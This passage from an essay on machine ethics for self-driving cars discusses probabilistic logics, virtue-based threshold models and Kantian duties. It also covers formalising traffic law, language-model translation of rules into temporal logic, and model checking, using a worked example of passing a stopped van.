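The participants were only moving a car on a screen, though, and had nothing at stake, unlike someone sitting in the car. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that 4,104 people took part, but only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly could complete the survey. The final sample matched the German population in age, sex and region, but people who understand such a task at the first attempt may think about risk differently from those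 who don't.

The results support a cost function that counts potential victims, but not one that favours the passengers, and they provide little basis for a large cyclist bonus. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on judgements of this kind because people make them before they know which side they will be on. However, a survey cannot show whether it is acceptable for a majority to decide how much risk a minority has to bear.

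### Logics that contain probabilities

Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) replaces the operators A and E of the branching logic CTL with a bound on a probability. The formula

P≤0.01 [F *collision*]

means that the probability of ever having a collision is at most 1%. (P no longer means "permitted".) The models are Markov chains, in which each state has arrows to possible next states and the probabilities on the arrows from a state add up to 1. If only one of the two possible collisions can happen under GO, their probabilities add up to 3%. The formula is then false of GO and true of WAIT and STOP.

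But this formula treats a light collision at 15 km/h like a fatal one. An engineer can add a stricter bound for serious collisions, or assign a harm to each state and bound the expected total harm. The model checker PRISM can check both bounds. With a bound of 0.1 on expected harm, WAIT and STOP pass and GO fails.

Markov decision processes add choices to Markov chains, so that in some states an agent chooses before chance determines what happens next. A PCTL formula is true of such a model if it holds however the agents choose. An engineer who has a good probability estimate for the pedestrian's behavior but none for the oncoming driver's can therefore model braking as the driver's choice, without assigning it a probability. In the worst case she does not brake, the probability of a head-on collision under GO is 100%, and GO fails every upper bound below 100%. GO guarantees nothing in stit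 logic for the same reason, since the outcome depends on what the other driver chooses.

PCTL has no operator for obligation. A deontic logic can supply one by ranking actions by expected value instead of dominance. The car then ought to ensure an outcome if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have since proposed such a logic, Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic. With the totals from the worked example, WAIT is the only optimal action, so the car ought to avoid a head-on collision and go round the van. Ranking by expected value therefore excludes GO, which DAU failed to do.

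However, WAIT does not guarantee that the pedestrian is unhurt, so the car has no obligation to see to it that she is unhurt. To describe its duty towards her, we need to put a probability inside the obligation and say that the car ought to keep the chance of hitting her at or below 1%. As in DAU, the obligations also depend on the designer's numbers. If the designer gives delay a weight of 0.05, the car ought to stay behind the van, but if the weight is 30, it ought to choose GO despite its 3% chance of a collision.

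### Inside the logic or in the planner

One reason to include risk in the logic is that some norms refer to it. A United Nations framework document, which Geisslinger and colleagues quote in their 2022 paper, requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". A language without probabilities cannot state this norm. The 2021 paper raises a related objection to rule-based approaches in general, that a car may do something dangerous to comply with rules that ignore how likely an outcome is. The argument for stating a car's values openly also applies to its attitude to risk, because the public can hardly judge that attitude if it exists only as weights in a planner.

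The argument for leaving risk to the planner is mostly practical. Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate the risk from each road user at every step of the plan by integrating over that road user's possible positions, headings and speeds. A model checker for PCTL usually needs a finite model with fixed probabilities, but the probabilities in driving change with every new sensor reading. A planner can also compare trajectories that differ by a few centimetres, for which a logic has no separate names. If the probabilities are guesses, a formal proof can make them look more reliable than they are.

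The 2022 planner suggests a way to divide the work. Its maximum acceptable risk is a norm, and a formula can state it without calculating any probabilities:

∀x (RoadUser(x) → *risk*(x) ≤ 0.5)

The planner supplies the value of *risk*(x) for each trajectory, just as it supplies speeds and distances for a formula in Signal Temporal Logic. In the van scene, the formula excludes GO, and the planner chooses between STOP and WAIT by total cost. The quantifier ∀x makes the limit protect each person individually, whereas a limit on the sum of all risks would allow the car to concentrate the danger on one person. The instruction to minimise risk when every trajectory exceeds the limit is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which a deontic logic can express.

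With the work divided this way, the logic cannot check the number it receives, and the formula does not cover a pedestrian whom the van hides from the car's sensors. A partial remedy, proposed in the 2021 framework, is to assign a slightly higher collision probability to trajectories that pass close to a hidden area. This remedy belongs in the planner, but a logical norm could require the planner to use it.

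A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre also does not limit the total risk over a longer period. If a car performs a thousand manoeuvres, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring somebody, it has about a 63% chance of injuring at least one person. Somebody has to decide whether the limit applies to a manoeuvre, a journey or a year of driving, and a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can directly enforce only a limit per manoeuvre.

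## Virtues built on norms

A limit on risk applies to one manoeuvre at a time, but calling a driver cautious means that she drives carefully in many kinds of situation, including some that no written rule covers. For example, she slows down and leaves room when a mattress falls off the lorry ahead or a loose horse trots along the road. Caution in this sense is a virtue, a stable disposition to act well in some respect.

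Virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from such dispositions, has revived over the last sixty years. According to Loveless, the revival began partly as a criticism of attempts to codify right action, because people who have made up their minds in advance may overlook what is special about a particular case. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) makes the more practical point that nobody can foresee all the exceptions that rules need. Lawmakers can cover the rest with vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leave courts to interpret them later, but a car behind a van has to act without a court's interpretation.

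### Whether a car can have a virtue

*Why teach virtue to a robot* (Love of All Wisdom, 2026) rejects the view that utilitarian and Kantian ethics suit robots. Its author, a philosopher, once argued that they suit robots but not human beings.

Musielewicz reached a similar conclusion about driverless cars in a 2019 dissertation supervised by Piotr Kulicki. The dissertation begins with whether such cars can be bearers of norms and normative agents, meaning agents that can follow legal and ethical norms. Musielewicz surveys what driverless cars are, where the technology is going and how the law regulates them, then examines whether they are agents and, if so, normative agents. Musielewicz then asks which ethics suits them. This order makes sense because no ethics suits a thing that cannot follow norms. A speed bump, for example, affects how people drive but cannot follow norms. A planner that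 could carry out GO but discards it because the line is solid is a more plausible candidate for a normative agent. Musielewicz finds shortcomings in the usual approaches to the ethics of driverless cars and adopts target-centred virtue ethics instead.

*Incorporating ethics into artificial intelligence*, an article in The Living Library, takes the opposite view. It argues that cars have no moral agency, that the word "autonomous" is misleading, and that there is little need to teach machines ethics because the ethical choices people have always made can deal with much of the problem.

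The disagreement matters less if "virtue" has a modest meaning. Bench-Capon calls an agent ethical in a weak sense if it behaves in a way that people would consider ethical in a human. The ethical theory belongs to its designers, and the agent needs no motives or understanding. AI4Europe draws on Aristotle, who explained "good" in terms of function. A good paring knife is sharp and flexible, and these properties are its virtues. A toaster or a car can have virtues in the same sense. A logic that describes how a car behaves only needs this modest meaning.

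### Hitting the target

Virtue ethicists disagree about what makes an act right. Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. Michael Slote judges an act by whether its motive is admirable, or at least not deplorable. In *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, Swanton (2001) objects that a virtuous person may lack the relevant knowledge and that a well-meaning person may act foolishly. Both accounts also fit self-driving cars badly, because a planner has no motives in the ordinary sense and a virtuous human driver is an imperfect model for software with different sensors and faster reactions.

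Swanton's own account has four parts:

- A virtue is a disposition to respond to the things in its *field* in an excellent or good enough way. The field is whatever the virtue is concerned with, such as dangerous situations in the case of courage.
- To hit the *target* of a virtue is to respond successfully to those things, in the way the virtue aims at in that context.
- An act is virtuous in a certain respect, such as generosity, if and only if it hits the target of that virtue.
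- An act is right if and only if it is virtuous overall.

The account builds on Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous act and an act that comes from virtue. Somebody who can't read may put a few words together correctly by accident or because someone prompts them. Similarly, an act can be just even if the agent doesn't have a just character. A virtuous act only has to achieve the virtue's aim, without the good motives, suitable emotions and practical wisdom that an act from virtue requires. WAIT can therefore be a cautious act even though the car feels no concern for the pedestrian.

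This does not work for every virtue. The target of determination, for example, is to keep trying hard, which is internal to the agent. But the virtues that matter most on the road have targets that other people can observe. Swanton mentions an Australian prime minister who put his arm round the Queen's waist, which many people considered disrespectful, and therefore wrong, whatever his motives. Similarly, a car that always stops half a metre from pedestrians may be safe but inconsiderate.

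An act can also hit one target and miss another, so Swanton has to explain what makes it virtuous overall. There is no fixed formula, because a feature that usually counts in favour of an act may count against it in a new case. In 2001, Swanton preferred to call an act right only if no better one was available. Miller, in *Target Centred Virtue Ethics*, a review of Swanton's 2021 book of the same name, reports that an act now only has to fall within an acceptable range, hitting the targets of the relevant virtues "to a sufficient extent". The newer standard is easier to apply to a planner, which compares many nearly identical trajectories.

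### What a logic needs

An engineer has to state the target in terms of outcomes and norms. For caution in the van scene, a formula in the probabilistic logic PCTL could be

P≤0.01 [F *hit*] ∧ P≥1 [¬*out* U *gone*]

The first half limits the chance of hitting the pedestrian to 1%. The second requires the car to stay out of the other lane until the oncoming car has passed. With the probabilities used earlier to calculate expected harm, STOP and WAIT meet this target, but GO does not.

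If the target of caution were that nobody gets hurt, GO would meet it whenever the oncoming driver braked and the pedestrian stayed put. Swanton accepts that luck can affect whether an act is right. In one of her examples, policy makers wisely restrict genetically modified food, but the food turns out to be harmless and their caution has deprived people of cheaper food. For a car, it seems better to state the target as a limit on the probability of harm, because the planner can't control luck.

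The language also needs a measure of how well an act does, since "to a sufficient extent" implies degrees. The robustness values of Signal Temporal Logic or the violation scores of a rulebook could supply one.

Finally, a disposition covers many situations, so the logic must quantify over them. Let *choice*(s) be the manoeuvre that the planner picks in situation s, and let *score* measure how well that manoeuvre hits the target of caution. Then the planner is cautious if

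∀s (*Field*(s) → *score*(*choice*(s), s) ≥ 0.8)

The quantifier ∀s covers more than the temporal operators G and A G because it includes other roads and other weather, even situations this car will never meet. Requiring a high score in every situation may be too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, people have virtues to different degrees, and full virtue is rare. The requirement could instead be a high score in 99.9% of situations, but then the logic needs a way to count situations or assign them probabilities.

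### Virtue as a set of thresholds

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents*, present a formal model of virtue that a machine could use to make decisions. They connect virtues to actions through values, such as safety. The expression v(x) stands for the degree to which a situation x promotes the value v, where x may be a state of affairs or the result of an action. The assessment covers the action and its circumstances as well as its consequences. The model then works as follows:

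1. The designers define each virtue as a set of minimum degrees, one for each value that is relevant to it.
2. An option satisfies a virtue if it reaches every one of these minimums.
3. An option is moral if it satisfies all the virtues.
4. If the agent prefers one moral option to all the other moral options, and to leaving things as they are, it should carry out that option.

Suppose that caution requires a score of at least 0.8 for safety and 0.3 for progress. With invented scores, the van scene looks like this:

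| Option | Safety | Progress | Does it satisfy caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 1.0 | 0 | No, too little progress |
| WAIT | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| GO | 0.2 | 0.9 | No, too little safety |

Only WAIT passes, so the car should carry it out if it prefers WAIT to leaving things as they are. Zurek (2021) describes a numerical scale on which no score can reach 1, so STOP would have to score slightly less, but the result would be the same. Caution includes progress because it lies between recklessness, as in GO, and timidity, as in STOP, just as Aristotle placed each virtue between two vices.

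A weighted sum of the scores would let enough progress make up for a lack of safety. With equal weights, WAIT scores highest with 1.5, ahead of GO with 1.1 and STOP with 1.0. But if progress counts three times as much as safety, GO gets 2.9 and WAIT only 2.7. With the thresholds, GO fails however highly the designers value progress, unless they lower the minimum for safety.

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek call options that fail a virtue "no-go zones". If the designers raise the minimum for safety to 0.95, all three options fail and the model cannot select one. The car must still do something, and even staying behind the van is one of the failed options. They consider this a matter of decision-making policy rather than virtue ethics, and suggest adding a rule for choosing the lesser evil. Such a rule is essential for a car, and would be a contrary-to-duty obligation.

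### Ranking values or learning them

Bench-Capon also starts from values, but he ranks them instead of setting minimums. His example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent can work, which demotes pleasure, or play, which promotes it. In winter, an agent that has played has no food and will die unless another agent shares some. The model is a diagram of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an action and the values it promotes or demotes. In Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's summary of the proposal, a virtue is an ordering of values. An agent that ranks life above pleasure has a reason to work in summer.

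In the van scene, an engineer could label STOP as promoting safety and demoting progress, GO as doing the reverse, and WAIT as promoting both. WAIT then wins under either ranking of the two values, without any numbers. However, the labels depend on an unstated risk threshold, because the engineer has to decide whether WAIT still promotes safety when it has a 1% chance of hitting the pedestrian. If it doesn't, WAIT gets the same labels as GO, and no ranking can separate them.

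Replacing the labels with the scores from the table doesn't help if the ranking is strict. STOP wins by 1.0 to 0.9 when safety comes first, and GO wins by 0.9 to 0.6 when progress comes first, so neither ranking selects WAIT. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek prefer thresholds for much the same reason, since thresholds prevent a machine from promoting one value so strongly that it neglects another.

Other researchers want machines to learn virtue. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a virtue-theoretic framework for artificial moral cognition. According to Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, Stenseke's earlier work favours neural networks and treats eudaimonia, or human flourishing, as a reward function that the machine maximises. This resembles how people acquire virtues, through practice and correction. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek agree that a machine could learn which actions lead to good results,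 but they want people to specify directly what counts as good. Otherwise nobody can be sure that the machine has learned the right thing. If the machine learned from human drivers, somebody would first have to select the good examples.

### Thresholds and norms

The requirement that safety be at least 0.8 has the same form as the risk limit in the ethical planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, and that limit is a norm. A virtue with two minimums is then a pair of norms. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek describe their model as partly consequentialist because it also considers results. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) use similar machinery for a different ethical theory in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, which also derives an agent's decisions from its values. So the machinery alone does not make something a model of virtue.

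Swanton's theory faces a similar objection. In *Target-centred virtue ethics*, Brunozzi and Brys (2023) argue that the theory's account of right action is not distinctive, although it is meant to set the theory apart from other forms of virtue ethics.

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek could reply that a threshold on a value differs from an ordinary traffic rule. A minimum for safety applies to mattresses and horses as well as solid lines, as long as the car can score its options, whereas a rule about solid lines applies only to them. The threshold lets designers control what the car's decisions aim at without listing forbidden actions. This is an advantage, although some norms, such as a duty to drive with care, are equally general.

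The advantage also depends on accurate scores, so the work that would have gone into writing exceptions goes into scoring instead. If nobody foresaw the horse, the scoring program may have no good estimate of how safe it is to pass one at 30 km/h, and a threshold doesn't help if the score is wrong. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek see evaluating the options as the main challenge and leave open whether a program can do it at all.

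Fixed thresholds also leave out the part of Swanton's theory that is hard to state as rules. Suppose the van driver calls out that a child has run behind the van. STOP would now be the cautious choice, but it still scores 0 for progress and fails the minimum. An engineer can lower the minimum to zero for situations where a child may be hidden, but must then list such situations in advance. A defeasible rule, under which progress counts unless something in the situation cancels it, would be more natural. It would also be closer to Swanton's theory, since Miller reports that rules such as "be kind" express default reasons that hold for the most part.

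If virtues reduce to norms in this way, an engineer can build them from obligations, scores and quantifiers, without a separate operator for virtue. The reduction fails only if right action depends so much on context that no finite set of conditions captures it. In that case, neither thresholds nor defeasible rules would be enough.

### One good manoeuvre and a disposition

If the car chooses WAIT once, we can say that it acted cautiously, but not that it is cautious. Perhaps it waited only because its camera froze for five seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to attribute a virtue on the basis of a single action, or even a series of similar ones, especially if we don't know the agent's reasons. For example, a car's behavior in a thousand encounters with vans is little evidence of how it behaves at roundabouts.

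Psychologists question whether virtue, even in humans, is a trait that carries over from one situation to another. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* discusses research on this question and on virtue's tendency to split into parts, such as values and behaviour, that are only weakly connected.

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's definitions judge one option at a time. In their summary of the model, however, they call a device moral if every decision it makes reaches the thresholds, which again requires a quantifier over situations. Their model could also help explain a car's reasons. If the planner records which threshold excluded each option, an investigator can see whether the car rejected GO for lack of safety or because a camera froze.

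Software has an advantage over people here because engineers can run the same planner through as many different situations as they can simulate. A planner that fails in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests in a row, so a planner that passes them all probably fails in less than 1% of situations. This holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations on the road, and engineers cannot sample situations they have not thought of.

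Donati (2026) instead infers dispositions from behaviour. People respond to a range of moral dilemmas and justify their answers, and a formal model represents their tendencies as dispositions that software can use. A similar method could describe a car's disposition based on its behaviour across many simulated scenes, but someone would still have to judge whether that disposition is a virtue.

Wapniarski (2025), in *Aristotelian Virtue Ethics as an Impasse Resolver*, regards continually improving algorithms to reduce the risk of accidents as the most "ethical" stance. This fits Aristotle's view that people become virtuous through practice. However, a disposition has to be stable, and each software update may change how the car responds in situations it used to handle well. Evidence that a car is cautious therefore applies to only one version of its software, and engineers have to repeat the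 tests for the next.

### Duties of right and duties of virtue

Wright, whose logic of law requires lawmakers to resolve conflicts between rules, objects to programming virtue in the first place. The objection rests on Kant's distinction between two kinds of duty. Others may rightfully enforce a duty of right, such as the duty to keep a contract. They may not enforce a duty of virtue, such as the general duty to help others, because people can reasonably disagree about what it requires in a particular case. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright gives three reasons for building machines around duties of right:

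- *Precision.* It is easier to determine what a law about helping at the scene of an accident requires than what helpfulness requires.
- *Freedom.* A machine that cannot freely choose its principles can only imitate ethical action. If future machines could choose them, forcing an ethics on them would violate their own freedom. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, so they avoid both problems.
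- *Paternalism.* Machines that act on popular ethical preferences may violate people's rights. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey with millions of participants, most people preferred to spare those of higher status.

The argument about freedom has little effect on a target-centred theory. Swanton separates the act from the state of mind behind it, so a car can hit the target of caution without choosing its principles. Kant's duties of virtue require the right motive, but Swanton's virtuous acts generally do not.

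Wright concludes that a moral machine must *first* be a rightful machine, which gives law priority but still leaves room for virtue. The planner would discard unlawful options first and apply virtues only to those that remain. In the van scene, the Highway Code permits the car to cross the line once the road is clear, but does not require it to. STOP and WAIT may then both be lawful, and the planner can use a threshold for progress to choose between them without overriding anyone's rights.

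A minimum score of 0.8 is at least as precise as most laws, provided the scoring method is public. Some laws also refer to virtues. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. That standard resembles Hursthouse's definition of right action, and it is an enforceable duty. So a car that has to meet such duties of right may need a description of careful driving anyway.

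The worry about paternalism is harder to answer. Suppose a manufacturer sets the minimum for consideration so high that the car waits behind the van until the pedestrian finishes a long phone call, and its passenger misses a train. Neither the passenger nor the drivers queuing behind agreed to that ideal of consideration. Publishing the minimums lets buyers choose another car, but it gives other road users no choice. A legislature could answer Wright's objection by setting the minimums for everyone, which would turn them into duties of right.

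## Turning traffic law into formulas and checking a car against them

A norm affects a car only once someone has turned it into formulas a program can evaluate. The formulas must mean what the law means, and a computer must be able to evaluate them in time. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center encountered the first requirement when they formalised part of the German road traffic act. They call it the congruence problem, meaning that the legal reading of a rule and the system's reading have to be the same. Their paper appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). The problem also affects a car's approval, because United Nations regulations require developers to demonstrate that an automated driving system complies with local traffic rules.

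### From the Highway Code to a formula

The UK Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. Before this rule can be turned into a formula, a lawyer has to decide what its terms mean. "Stationary" presumably doesn't cover a van that has stopped for two seconds in a queue. "Necessary" could mean that the car cannot fit past the van in its own lane, or that it has already waited a reasonable time. The road might have to be clear only when the car pulls out, or for as long as it is in the other lane. The lawyer's decisions are valid for one country only. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken's study of Dutch law, gives passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden as an example of something illegal but socially acceptable.

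Suppose the lawyer decides that the van must have stood still for longer than a brief stop in traffic, that the car must be unable to fit past it, and that the road must be clear at the moment the car pulls out. The engineer then defines a predicate for each condition, using quantities the car can measure:

- *stopped*: the van's speed has been below 0.1 m/s for at least 10 s.
- *noRoom*: the free width beside the van is less than the car's width plus 0.5 m.
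- *clear*: the car can see the other lane up to a distance D, and no vehicle is on that stretch.

The thresholds for *stopped* and *noRoom* are guesses, which the engineer could improve with recorded traffic data. D depends on the manoeuvre. Under WAIT, the car spends 12 s in the other lane, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h would approach it at 18.1 m/s, so D is about 217 m. If a bend limits the view to 150 m, the road never counts as clear at this passing speed. Passing at 25 km/h would reduce D to 150 m, but the car would then need 7.5 m instead of 3.5 m to stop for the pedestrian.

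With these predicates, the rule becomes a formula of temporal logic:

G(¬*out* ∧ X *out* → *stopped* ∧ *noRoom* ∧ *clear*)

The formula requires all three conditions to be true at the last moment before the car enters the other lane. The engineer then tests the formula on trajectories for which the lawyer already knows the answer. STOP satisfies it because the car never crosses the line. In GO, the car spends 3.6 s in the other lane with a closing speed of 27.8 m/s, so D is 100 m. The oncoming car is 90 m away at that point, so GO violates the formula. WAIT satisfies it if the car can see 217 m of empty road.

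Suppose the van drives off while the car is beside it. The car was entitled to pull out, so the formula is true. The rule that the car must return within five seconds of passing the van is also true, because the car never passes it. The car could therefore drive beside the van in the wrong lane for a kilometre without violating either formula, so the engineer has to add a rule for abandoned overtaking and test again.

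### Vague terms in Dutch traffic law

Much of traffic law is easier to formalise than other law. Prakken finds that the Dutch rules are fairly few, seldom change and rarely mention a driver's state of mind. Most have a clear if–then form, and the law settles many conflicts between them. Traffic lights have priority over signs about giving way, temporary signs over permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions over both signs and rules. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies.

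An engineer can encode such priorities with the superiority relation of defeasible logic. For cars that do not reason about the law themselves, Prakken suggests that a program then convert the priorities into explicit exceptions. For example, one Dutch article obliges drivers to keep to the right, another lifts this obligation in a motorway traffic jam, and a third obliges drivers to follow an officer's instructions. After the conversion, the first rule obliges the car to keep to the rightmost lane if it is on a public road *and no exception applies*, and a separate list contains the two exceptions. A designer who wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a traffic jam can link this behaviour to the clause that allows it. Because a program does the conversion, nobody has to rewrite the rule by hand when the law gains an exception.

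Prakken also sees no need for a systematic account of time. That may be true of the law's wording, but the German formulas for stop signs and for vehicles that cut in each needed a three-second limit.

The vaguest terms are in a few general articles. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids causing danger or impeding traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and because it takes priority over the specific rules, it is also an unwritten exception to each of them. Prakken illustrates the ban on impeding traffic with a Google self-driving car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it. Google had limited the car to 25 mph for safety. In the Netherlands, holding up traffic this way would violate Article 5.

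Liability law is a further reason for cars to drive carefully. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner is liable under Dutch law unless the owner can prove force majeure, and courts seldom accept that defence. They expect drivers to allow for people who suddenly cross the road or cycle without lights. If the victim is under 14, the defence almost never succeeds. In the van scene, the owner would therefore probably be liable if the pedestrian stepped out without looking, even if the car had obeyed every specific rule. Prakken concludes that a car should avoid collisions at all reasonable costs, but the courts have not produced clear rules about what is reasonable. Machine learning on past judgments would not help much, because it requires many consistent cases and a known, stable set of relevant factors, which Dutch case law does not provide.

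Prakken proposes that industry, government and possibly insurers agree on standards for cars. A standard need not capture the full meaning of a vague term, as long as a car that follows it stays within the law. The distance of 217 m for a clear road could be such a standard. The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes two other sources of thresholds. One research group used hundreds of recorded lane changes to determine how far a car must drift sideways before it interferes with others. Another allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5%, to match how the limits are enforced in practice. Thresholds based on practice make a car easier to drive alongside, but they can build common violations, such as speeding, into the standard.

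### Correct and complete encodings

To judge an encoding, Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021), in *Correctness and Completeness of Programming Instructions for Traffic Circulation*, compare the norms that people expect a car to observe with the instructions it has actually acquired, whether through programming or training. They define two properties:

- The instructions are *correct* if there is no relevant situation in which following them leads the car to violate the norms.
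- They are *complete* if they enable the car to comply with the norms in every relevant situation.

Correct instructions may be stricter than the law. On a road with a limit of 120 km/h, instructions to stay below 100 km/h or below 80 km/h are both correct. Google's limit of 25 mph was correct with respect to the speed limit but not the whole traffic code, which also forbids impeding traffic. Testing each rule separately would not have revealed this.

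Permissions are a problem for both definitions, because nobody can violate a permission. If an engineer encodes the ban on crossing a solid line but forgets the exception for passing stationary vehicles, the car stays behind the van until the van moves. Unless another norm forbids obstruction, the car violates nothing, so the encoding counts as correct and complete even though it omits part of the law.

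Glavaničová and Pascucci apply the same two ideas to priorities. The encoded order must include every priority in the norms and add no others. In their example, a pedestrian steps onto an Italian road away from any crossing, and a driver can avoid her only by moving into the emergency lane, which Italian law reserves for emergency stops. A human driver knows that the pedestrian's life matters more than the lane rule, even though the Italian code does not say so. An automated car needs this priority in its instructions. Glavaničová and Pascucci would rank fundamental ethical principles, such as protecting lives, above all traffic conventions.

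They doubt that anyone can achieve completeness in general, because traffic situations vary too much. They suggest starting with one category of vehicle and one category of street, then gradually adding others. Their comparison also helps after an accident. If the car's instructions differ from the norms, the encoding needs revision. If the car didn't follow its instructions, investigators should look for a malfunction or outside interference.

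### Translation by language models

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand takes a lot of work from people who understand both law and logic, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models. TR2MTL (2024), an early system by Manas and colleagues, gives a language model a list of temporal operators and two worked examples. Each example splits a traffic rule into parts, translates the parts and combines them into a formula of Metric Temporal Logic (MTL). The model must then do the same with a new rule.

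The researchers compiled 50 pairs of rules and formulas, mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and German law. They ran the system five times on each rule, took the majority answer and checked it by hand.

| Model | Correct with step-by-step examples | Correct with plain examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.91% | 43.75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.66% | 39.58% |
| StarCoder | 50.00% | 12.50% |
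| Falcon-7b | 37.50% | 12.50% |
| Bloomz | 22.91% | 10.41% |

The percentages are consistent with a test on 48 rules, presumably because two of the 50 served as examples. If so, GPT-4 got 35 right and GPT-3.5-turbo got 32, a difference too small to rank them. Both models are 2023 versions, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do.

All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical, but the most common mistake was a wrong logical connective, which a parser cannot detect. For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", which means at either, so the formula needs "or". With "and", the rule would apply only to a car that is at both at once. This almost never happens, so nearly every car would count as complying, whatever it did.

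The researchers also interpreted some of the law themselves before giving the text to the model. German law requires drivers to choose a speed at which they always have the vehicle under control. The researchers replaced vague phrases like "under control" with concrete conditions such as driving below the speed limit. But a car on an icy road can keep to the speed limit and still be out of control, so even a perfect translation of the replacement would not match the law.

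The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes a more ambitious use, in which a language model interprets the law during the drive. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system retrieves the relevant law, and the model infers that the car should stop. This could make it easier to adapt a car to another country, but the survey calls the approach experimental and warns that language models may invent rules or misinterpret exceptions. According to the survey, it is safer to have legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English and a conventional program convert them into MTL. The same sentence then always produces the same formula, and lawyers can check the sentence without knowing MTL.

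### Model checking before deployment

Model checking tests whether a formula is true of a mathematical model of the car or its controller. It covers everything that can happen in the model, including rare events that a road test would probably miss. Most of the effort goes into building the model and searching it. The result applies to the real car only if the model is accurate.

Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, model the traffic rules themselves as timed automata. A timed automaton consists of locations, transitions between them and clocks. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the automaton can take it. Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code, on junctions, requires drivers to watch out for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap.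 Alves and Schwammberger first draw a diagram of these steps and then turn it into an automaton:

1. The car starts away from the junction and moves to the location "at the junction" when it is close enough.
2. It may go on to look for a gap only if there is no potential collision with another road user and no pedestrian ahead.
3. A clock makes this check take a certain amount of time.
4. If there is a safe gap and the earlier conditions are still true, the car enters the junction. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

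The guards are formulas of the spatial logic that describes free and occupied stretches of road. The automaton for Rule 171, on stop signs, is similar, but its guard only tests whether the car has recognised the sign and the white line. The clock allows time to stop, but no condition checks the car's speed, because Alves and Schwammberger leave the car's actions for later work. A car that rolls slowly over the line into a safe gap would therefore satisfy the automaton but break the rule.

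They next plan to run several of these automata in parallel in the model checker UPPAAL to find rules that conflict. For example, the rule about red lights may conflict with the green arrow that allows cars to turn on red. They also point out that a car needs another plan when a traffic light is broken, or it may wait forever.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use model checking to determine whether a car *has* a certain obligation under Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), the logic that derives obligations from the values of histories. Their model is an automaton whose transitions have actions and weights, and the weights along a history determine its value. To check whether the car ought to see to it that φ, the program

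1. lists the actions available in the current state;
2. constructs, for each action, a version of the automaton that begins with that action;
3. computes the highest and lowest value of any history in that version;
4. discards every action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action;
5. uses an existing model checker for CTL* to test whether each remaining action guarantees φ.

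The car has an obligation to bring about a result if every action left after step 4 guarantees that result. With the original values for the van scene, STOP ranges from 4 to 5, GO from 0 to 3 and WAIT from 8 to 9. Only WAIT is left after step 4, so the car ought to do whatever WAIT guarantees.

Step 4 is cruder than the definition of DAU because it compares only the actions' highest and lowest values, not their values for each choice by the other agents. Suppose GO is worth 7 if the oncoming driver brakes and 0 if she doesn't, WAIT is worth 8 if she brakes and 6 if she doesn't, and STOP keeps its values of 4 and 5. WAIT is better than both other options whatever she does, so under DAU it is the only optimal action, and the car ought to avoid a head-on collision. But the algorithm as printed keeps GO, because GO's highest value, 7, is not below the lowest value of WAIT or STOP. Since GO does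 not guarantee avoiding a collision, the algorithm does not detect the obligation.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their program on a published controller for joining and leaving a motorway. Earlier work had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses this controller. The model checker confirmed that the car can join the motorway, can reach the exit lane within four steps and can avoid collisions. Yet the car had no obligation to avoid a collision, even at the next step, except after it had given up trying to join. Another car without the controller could always drive into it, so none of the first car's actions guaranteed avoiding a collision. The car still had no such obligation under the condition that no collision ever happens, because avoiding collisions still depended on both cars.

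They then added a second car to the model, which removed most of the ways to collide, and gave yielding a high weight. The car now had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. But an ambulance, which had permission to leave the motorway early in the original model, could now lose that permission after a considerate merge, because the optimal action was to stay on the motorway for at least one more step. An engineer might not notice this from the weights alone.

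A positive result does not show that the car meets the obligation. The car will meet it if its controller always chooses an optimal action, but that requires a separate check.

### Monitoring and planning on the road

A monitor evaluates formulas on a single trajectory, which takes much less computation than searching a model. If a rule looks back three seconds and the sensors give 25 readings a second, the monitor needs to store only about 75 readings, however long the drive lasts. Rules with deadlines are harder to monitor because the monitor may not detect a violation until the deadline has passed.

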